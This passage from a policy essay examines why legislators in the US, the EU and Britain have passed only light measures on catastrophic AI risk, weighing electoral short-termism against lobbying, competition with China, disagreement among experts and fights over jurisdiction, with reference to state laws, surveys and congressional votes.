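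The incidents have led to many proposals but no federal statute. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). The House was due to be away until early November, which left few working weeks before a new Congress with different majorities took office in January. It is therefore too early to call the lack of a law a failure to respond.

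Since the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Members of Congress are also trying to add limits on selling advanced AI chips to China to the annual defence bill. That effort gained support after a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia, so it is driven more by fears about China than by the July incidents.

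Congress moved faster on energy. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25, with support from both parties, to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which includes protection for households against the energy costs of data centres. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors at the time. Some senators had a separate reason to support the energy bill, because it also changes the rules for energy permits.

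### Whether the measures were cheap

Most of the measures that American politicians have adopted against catastrophic risk place little burden on developers. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which the largest companies can easily afford. The accord is even less of a burden because no court can enforce it.

The history of these laws is better evidence of politicians' priorities than their content, because in both California and New York politicians considered a more demanding measure and chose a weaker one. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and a year later he signed the weaker SB 53. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million, but the governor negotiated the maximum down to $3 million before signing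 it.

Politicians seem to weaken many kinds of AI rules when companies object, not only those on catastrophic risk. Colorado's AI Act dealt with harms such as discrimination in hiring and lending. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notifying people, which the privacy group EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Abbott's pause on data-centre permits also did less than promised. Weak rules on catastrophic risk therefore do not prove that the rules are weak because the danger is invisible.

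A few actions were politically difficult. The Commerce Department used export controls to make an Anthropic model unavailable for about 18 days in June, before the incidents. The theory does not easily explain this, although officials used an existing power and no legislator had to vote for it. The other main exception is the EU's power to withdraw a model, but the Commission has had that power for only a few months, and it is not yet clear whether it would use it against a popular product.

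### What legislators themselves think

The theory is mainly about politicians who act against their own better judgment, so testing it requires knowing their private opinions, and there is little evidence of those. Newsweek's ratings draw on voting records and public statements, which politicians make with voters in mind. The ratings put the average Republican and the average Democrat close together on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. The parties differed sharply only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. This fits the idea that politicians take distinct positions mainly where voters notice, but it may also reflect loyalty to a president who promoted data centres.

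Politicians are more likely to reveal what they really think in anonymous surveys. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials across the US in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about it. Most supported federal oversight. Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys, though Democrats remained more consistently in favour.

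The officials worried mainly about the same near-term harms as their voters, and their answers do not suggest that they were hiding a fear of catastrophe. If members of Congress are similar, their focus on chatbots and electricity bills may be sincere. But local officials do not handle national security, and they were surveyed before AI agents could do much without help.

In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems by December 2025. Because they chose to sign, they are not a representative sample of parliamentarians, but their support shows that a minority was concerned while the government put off its AI bill. An anonymous survey of a representative sample of legislators would come much closer to testing the theory if it had separate questions on how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how many votes they would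 gain by acting on the risk.

### Other explanations for inaction

Lobbying is the most obvious alternative. A company that would have to pay for a safety rule has a strong reason to fight it, and blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. Supporters need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

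Lobbying probably explains why AI laws are weakened better than why they are missing. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, and 99 senators voted against the moratorium that much of the industry wanted. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Lobbying and short-termism also reinforce each other, because lobbyists can block a law more easily if few voters would notice its absence.

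Competition with China gives politicians a non-electoral reason to hesitate. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the US would lose its lead and the danger might remain. But this argument applies at least as strongly to data centres, which the industry needs in order to grow, and many politicians turned against them anyway. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had not resonated where it needed to. Fear of China probably influences the administration more than it influences candidates.

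Disagreement among experts may be a better explanation. A legislator who hears respected scientists dispute whether AI could cause a catastrophe can reasonably start by requiring safety plans and incident reports, which would also provide information for later laws. Such caution is hard to distinguish from short-termism because both lead to light requirements. If the evidence of danger became much stronger, a cautious legislator would support stricter rules, while a short-sighted one would still wait for voters to demand them.

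Some of the delay comes from arguments over who should be in charge. Incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees, according to Lau and colleagues. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, thinks Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as children's online safety to the states. Earlier in 2026, he withdrew his bill on safety plans and incident reports, but he intends to reintroduce it.

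Ideology matters most in the White House. Trump cannot run again, so fear of losing re-election cannot explain why he prefers voluntary agreements to binding rules. He may be protecting his party or the companies that support him, but he has consistently argued that regulation would hold back American industry. The division is less clear in Congress. Republicans have sponsored bills on AI audits, liability for hacking by AI agents and tests for nuclear risks, and nearly all of the Republican majority rejected the moratorium on state laws.
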